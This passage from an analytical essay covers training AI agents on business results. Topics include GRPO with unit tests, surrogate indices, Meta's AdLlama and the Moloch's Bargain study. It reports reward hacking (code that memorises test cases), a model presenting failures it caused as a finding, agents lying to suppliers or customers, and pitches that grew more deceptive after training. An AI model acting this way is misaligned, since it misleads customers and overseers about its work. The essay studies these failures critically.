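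Some agents fail to protect themselves even when the rules make survival depend on it. Euronews (2026) describes five simulated worlds in which the company Emergence AI required agents to earn energy or die. According to Fortune (2026), the world run by GPT-5-mini lasted seven days because its agents failed to prioritize their own survival. The Gemini world lasted the full 15 days, with 683 crimes. The worlds had the same rules, so the model probably mattered more than the threat of death, though one run per model is weak evidence.

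Clear warnings about a budget don't guarantee that agents will use it carefully either. In *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), agents had to turn their own abilities into a cheap tool that could do a task without them. They could track their usage, and their instructions warned that the run would end when the budget ran out. Still, 21 of 60 runs used up the token budget, and eight of those ended without the required output. In one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, like the Gemma models, had the right idea but didn't act on it. It noted that it should watch the budget, then started a script that sent thousands of requests to a model and soon used up the budget.

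An agent can save money without using good judgment, as MMM-Bench's idle winner would show. *EcoAgent-Bench* (2026) tests agents both on tasks where they should spend more and on tasks where they should save. One of its measures takes the lower of the two accuracy scores, so an agent can't do well on it by always choosing the cheapest tool.

Kempner Institute's *Building an Economy of AI Minds* describes a different system, in which agents bid virtual money for the chance to work on part of a task. Agents that help complete the task earn money and get more chances to act, while those that repeatedly take unhelpful actions lose money and may drop out. The group can improve without any single agent learning from its losses, but only if there are enough tasks to distinguish bad agents from unlucky ones.

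## Training on quick checks and training on business results

Training changes a model's weights, unlike a cost display or a new prompt, so it could weaken a habit, such as giving a discount to every customer who asks, in every copy of the model at once. Agents may run shops badly because developers have trained them mostly on quick checks and rarely on business results. If so, models should do best at work that a computer can check, and training on business results should help them run shops better.

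### How a passed test changes a model

Suppose a developer wants a model to get better at repairs like the one to the postage program. With GRPO, the training algorithm described earlier, and unit tests as the verifiable reward, training could go like this:

1. The model attempts the repair eight times from the same starting point. The attempts differ because the model picks each token partly at random.
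2. A script runs the 200 unit tests on each attempt. An attempt scores 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. Suppose two attempts pass.
3. The training program subtracts the group's average, 0.25, from each score. The two successes now have 0.75 each and the six failures −0.25 each.
4. The program adjusts the weights to make the successful attempts slightly more likely and the failed ones slightly less likely.
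5. The updated model moves on to another task, and the cycle repeats thousands of times.

In its simplest form, the adjustment in the fourth step is

change in weights ∝ Σ Aᵢ × ∇ log p(attemptᵢ)

Here Aᵢ is the adjusted score of attempt i, and p is the probability the model gave that attempt. ∇ log p is the direction to move the weights to make the attempt more likely, and a negative score reverses that direction.

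The developer only has to be able to recognize a correct repair, which is usually much easier than supplying one. But the model has to succeed sometimes, because if all eight attempts fail, they all have an adjusted score of zero and the weights don't change. A model that succeeds a quarter of the time has a 90 percent chance of producing both a success and a failure in eight attempts. For a model that succeeds 1 percent of the time, the chance is only about 8 percent.

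The method also rewards anything that passes the check. A program that recognized the 200 test cases and returned the expected answers would score as well as one with a repaired postage calculation.

### A quarter's profit as a reward

Profit is easy to check, since anyone with the accounts can calculate it. The difficulty is in the other steps.

Suppose each attempt means running a shop for three months. No two attempts can have the same customers, so the developer would have to use eight similar shops on different streets, and their profits would also differ because of location and luck. If those differences have a standard deviation of $5,000 and a better way of setting prices adds $500 a quarter, then by the rule of thumb used earlier, the developer would need 1,600 shops with each method to detect the improvement.

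The training program can't update the weights until the quarter ends, so 1,000 updates in a row would take 250 years. Opening more shops would make each update more reliable but wouldn't make it come sooner. The quarter's profit is also the only score for about 750 decisions. And the owner can lose the business after a failed quarter, whereas a failed repair wastes only a little computing time.

Some shopkeeping skills can be tested without waiting for the accounts, though. A developer could write a program that generates 10,000 imaginary shops, each with supplier invoices, a delivery rate somewhere in the email and a customer asking for a price. A script could check whether the agent's quote covered the full cost as quickly as a unit test runs. This would train the skill that the agent lacked when it sold tungsten cubes without finding out what they cost. Slow business results therefore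 don't prevent developers from teaching a model to check its costs. If models haven't learned to do so reliably, a more likely reason is that developers have put more effort into other exercises.

A simulator can even let a model practice a whole quarter repeatedly, which is how Qwen-3 4B got better at the beer game. But Long and colleagues tested it in the same game, so the result doesn't show that it would manage a real warehouse better. A model trained in a simulator learns whatever raises the simulated score, and in Vending-Bench 2 that can include lying to suppliers.

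### Work graded by software and work graded by people

*Research Update* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared automatic and human grading of the same work. METR gave 18 real tasks from two large open-source software projects to agents from early 2025. The agents often wrote code that worked but that the projects could not easily use as it was, because it lacked tests or had poor formatting or quality. METR concluded that automatic scores may overestimate how useful agents are. Those agents are long out of date and 18 tasks is a small sample, but it is still true that tests measure whether code works, while maintainers also have to read it and change it later.

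Epoch AI, a research group, tests models on its employees' work and grades them by the standards it applies to employees. In the October 2026 round, it gave six models 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the criteria on average. Models generally did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that required judgment or picking up a style from examples.

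In one task, Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit so low that 22 percent of runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) covers six models, none of which met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 met 82 percent of the criteria and GPT-6.2 Astra met 65 percent, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. A lack of automatic checks doesn't obviously explain the 17-point difference, because work such as graphic design is equally hard for both developers to check automatically.

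Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, none of which its staff found useful. In METR's tests, models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The summary adds that reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm.

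In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see "a growing chasm" between AI performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but object that most tests of whether it can automate AI research use easily verified tasks. In their own open-ended test, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading agents produced.

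One would expect this pattern if models lack skills that nobody could easily reward in training. But open-ended tasks may be harder for other reasons. To plan a research project well, a model may need to know what colleagues have already tried, and much of that was never written down. Such tasks may also require good judgment, which takes people years to develop.

The grading standards also differ. A unit test checks whether a program works, while Epoch counts a task as failed if the result misses any of the criteria. This difference seems to matter, since in METR's comparison a reviewer found code inadequate even though it had passed its tests. Some of the apparent gap between coding and open-ended work may therefore come from stricter grading. To test more directly whether missing feedback explains the gap, a developer could pay people to grade thousands of attempts at open-ended tasks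 and train one copy of a model on the grades. The developer could then compare it with a copy that received the same amount of extra training in coding.

Progress on freelance work is evidence against a strong version of the explanation. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes the Remote Labor Index, in which human evaluators compare an agent's work on real freelance projects, such as architecture and video, with a paid professional's. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reports that the best agents matched or beat the professional on 2.5 percent of projects in October 2025 and 16.1 percent in July 2026. Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Fable 5.2 in November. A script can't check whether a client would accept an architect's drawing, so either skills learned from automatic checks carry over to such work or developers have found other ways to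 reward it, perhaps by having another model grade it.

All this is only indirect evidence about shops. A person can judge a chart within a minute but may struggle to say what makes it good, while a shop's profit has an exact definition but takes months to measure. A developer who hired thousands of skilled graders would make progress on charts but still not know what the shop would earn next quarter.

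### Training on clicks

Some business results arrive quickly enough to train on. Meta's advertising system includes a model that suggests variations of an advertiser's text. Its first versions imitated selected examples. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta then trained a version called AdLlama on the share of people who had clicked on past advertisements.

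Advertisers on Facebook had long tried several texts for the same advertisement while keeping the image, title and target audience fixed. Jiang and colleagues collected pairs of such texts and trained a second model, called a reward model, to predict which text in each pair had drawn more clicks. The reward model gives each text a score r, and the standard formula for learning from such pairs turns two scores into a probability:

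P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Two texts with equal scores each have a 50 percent chance, and a one-point lead raises the higher-scoring text's chance to about 73 percent. Predicting each text's click rate separately worked less well because it made the reward model worse at ranking similar texts.

AdLlama next wrote new texts, the reward model scored them, and reinforcement learning adjusted AdLlama's weights to make high-scoring texts more likely. The training also penalized long texts and large departures from the earlier model.

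From February to April 2024, Meta randomly assigned 34,849 US advertisers either AdLlama or the best imitation model. Over the 10 weeks, AdLlama raised the click rate by 6.7 percent, from about 3.1 to 3.3 percent of views. Based on the published standard error, the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from under 1 percent to about 13 percent. Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5 percent more variations, which suggests they liked its output better.

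This is good evidence that training on a commercial result can improve that result. But an advertisement's results are much easier to learn from than a shop's. Each text is a single decision with its own click rate, so credit assignment is simple. Advertisers had also tried different texts side by side, so the data included results for the alternatives, which a shop's accounts lack. The comparison may not be perfect, because Facebook's system tends to favor texts that are doing well and might show two texts to somewhat different people. Delay hardly mattered, because Meta trained the model in a single round on results that had already come in.

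Jiang and colleagues would have preferred to use purchases, which most advertisers want, but they chose clicks as a proxy because purchases are sparse and far noisier. By the rule of thumb used earlier, telling a click rate of 3.1 percent from one of 3.3 percent takes about 124,000 views of each text. If 2 percent of clicks lead to a purchase, detecting the same relative difference in purchases would take about 6.4 million views of each text. The reward model did not need that many views of every text because it could combine weak evidence from many pairs, but the difference of about 50 times shows why Meta used clicks.

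Jiang and colleagues call the extra clicks a substantial improvement in advertisers' return on investment, but that follows only if the additional visitors buy about as often as other visitors. If the new text attracts curious people who don't buy, an advertiser who pays by the click could be worse off. Measuring the effect on sales would require an enormous experiment, as Lewis and Rao found.

Cursor's training on users' reactions has the same advantages. A programmer reacts to a suggested change soon after seeing it, and the company can link the reaction to that suggestion. At one new version every five hours, Cursor could release more than 400 versions in the three months between a shop's quarterly profit figures. The reactions are still a proxy, because a programmer may accept code that causes trouble a year later.

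### Forecasting a slow result from quick ones

A business with good records can do better than pick a single quick measure. It can use old data to learn how several early signs predict a later result, and then use the prediction in place of the result. Economists call such a prediction a surrogate index. If S stands for the early signs and Y for the later result, the index is

f(S) = expected Y, given S

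and the estimated effect of a change is the average of f(S) with the change minus the average without it.

Suppose a shop's records show that customers who return within two weeks bring in an average of $60 of profit over a year, while the others bring in $10. The shop tries a friendlier refund policy on a random half of its new customers. After two weeks, 26 percent of that half have returned, compared with 20 percent of the rest. The predicted profit per customer is 0.20 × $60 + 0.80 × $10 = $20 under the old policy and 0.26 × $60 + 0.74 × $10 = $23 under the new one. The shop can therefore estimate a gain of $3 per customer 50 weeks before the year ends, and the estimate leaves out much of the random variation in what customers spend later in the year.

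For the estimate to be right, the change must affect the year's profit only through the early signs in the index. The old relationship between those signs and profit must also hold for the new customers, which it might not if a competitor has opened across the street since the shop collected its records. Finally, the shop needs a fair comparison between the two groups, which random assignment provides here.

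Dishonesty can easily break the first condition. Suppose the shop's agent instead falsely tells new customers that their discount expires in 14 days, and 26 percent return. The index again predicts a gain of $3. But if the customers find out and stop coming, and each one who returned brings in only $25, the average per customer is 0.26 × $25 + 0.74 × $10 = $13.90. The shop has then lost $6.10 per customer instead of gaining $3.

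Training makes such errors more likely than a one-time experiment does. In an experiment, a manager tests one idea that seemed sensible, while reinforcement learning tries thousands of variations and strengthens whatever raises the index, including actions that raise it only because the prediction is wrong. Historical records are little help with these actions if nobody in the past was trying to raise the index. A developer can add early signs of trouble, such as complaints and refund requests, and correct the index as real annual results come in, though a new shop has no annual results to start from.

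### Pitches that win and mislead

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested what happens when researchers train models to win over an audience. Two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, wrote sales pitches for real Amazon products, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about news articles.

The model wrote two texts about each product, candidate or article. GPT-4o mini played 20 people with different biographies, who each chose the text they preferred, and the researchers trained the model on the majority's choice. In a second method, they also trained it to predict what the audience thought of each text. GPT-4o then looked for false or harmful content in the models' texts about products, candidates and articles that they had not seen in training. The models had instructions to stay truthful.

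The table shows results for the second method. A win rate of 50 percent would mean training made no difference to the model's success.

| Task and model | Win rate against the untrained model | False content before training | False content after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
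| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |

False content became more common in five of the six cases. Populist language in the campaign statements and encouragement of harmful behavior in the posts also rose in both models. El and Zou conclude that competition for customers, votes and attention makes models less honest.

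The evidence that training increased deception in sales is weaker than it looks from the headline figures. El and Zou report a 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing, which is Llama's increase from 2.28 to 2.60 percent. Across the 1,024 products in the test, that is about three more misleading pitches, a difference that chance could easily produce. They pair this rise with a 6.3 percent gain in sales, but that gain came from the first training method, under which deceptive pitches rose by only 5.7 percent. Qwen's increase on social media, from about 17 false posts to 49, is much too large to be explained by which articles happened to be chosen. El and Zou repeated the search for false content three times, but this does not show how much the results would vary if they repeated the training.

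Qwen's sales pitches became misleading more often after training, even though they won hardly any more customers. Perhaps training a model on its own writing makes it less careful with facts, whichever versions the audience prefers. A copy trained on versions picked at random would help to separate this effect from that of the audience's preferences, but El and Zou compared their trained models only with untrained ones.

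The results also depend on the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiments with simulated people defined by traits such as age, education and income instead of biographies. Misleading pitches and populist language increased again. On average, false content in campaign statements did not change, and encouragement of harmful behavior fell slightly.

Simulated customers might also reward different things from real ones. To check this, El and Zou showed people pairs of product descriptions, one by the trained Llama model and one by the untrained model, and asked which would make them more likely to buy. People chose the trained model's description in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2 percent, close to its win rate in the simulation. The improvement carried over to real people, but the test covered only one model and one narrow skill, and people said what they would buy without spending money.

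El and Zou acknowledge that real users can draw on outside knowledge and punish false claims, but that punishment may come only after the sale. One trained model described a watch case as soft, flexible silicone, although the product information never mentioned silicone. The simulated customers chose before any case arrived, and so did the people in the follow-up test. If the case turned out to be hard plastic, a real shop would get the sale today and the return, refund and bad review weeks later. Training that counted only the sale would reward the false claim. To correct it, a developer would have to wait for the returns or predict them well.
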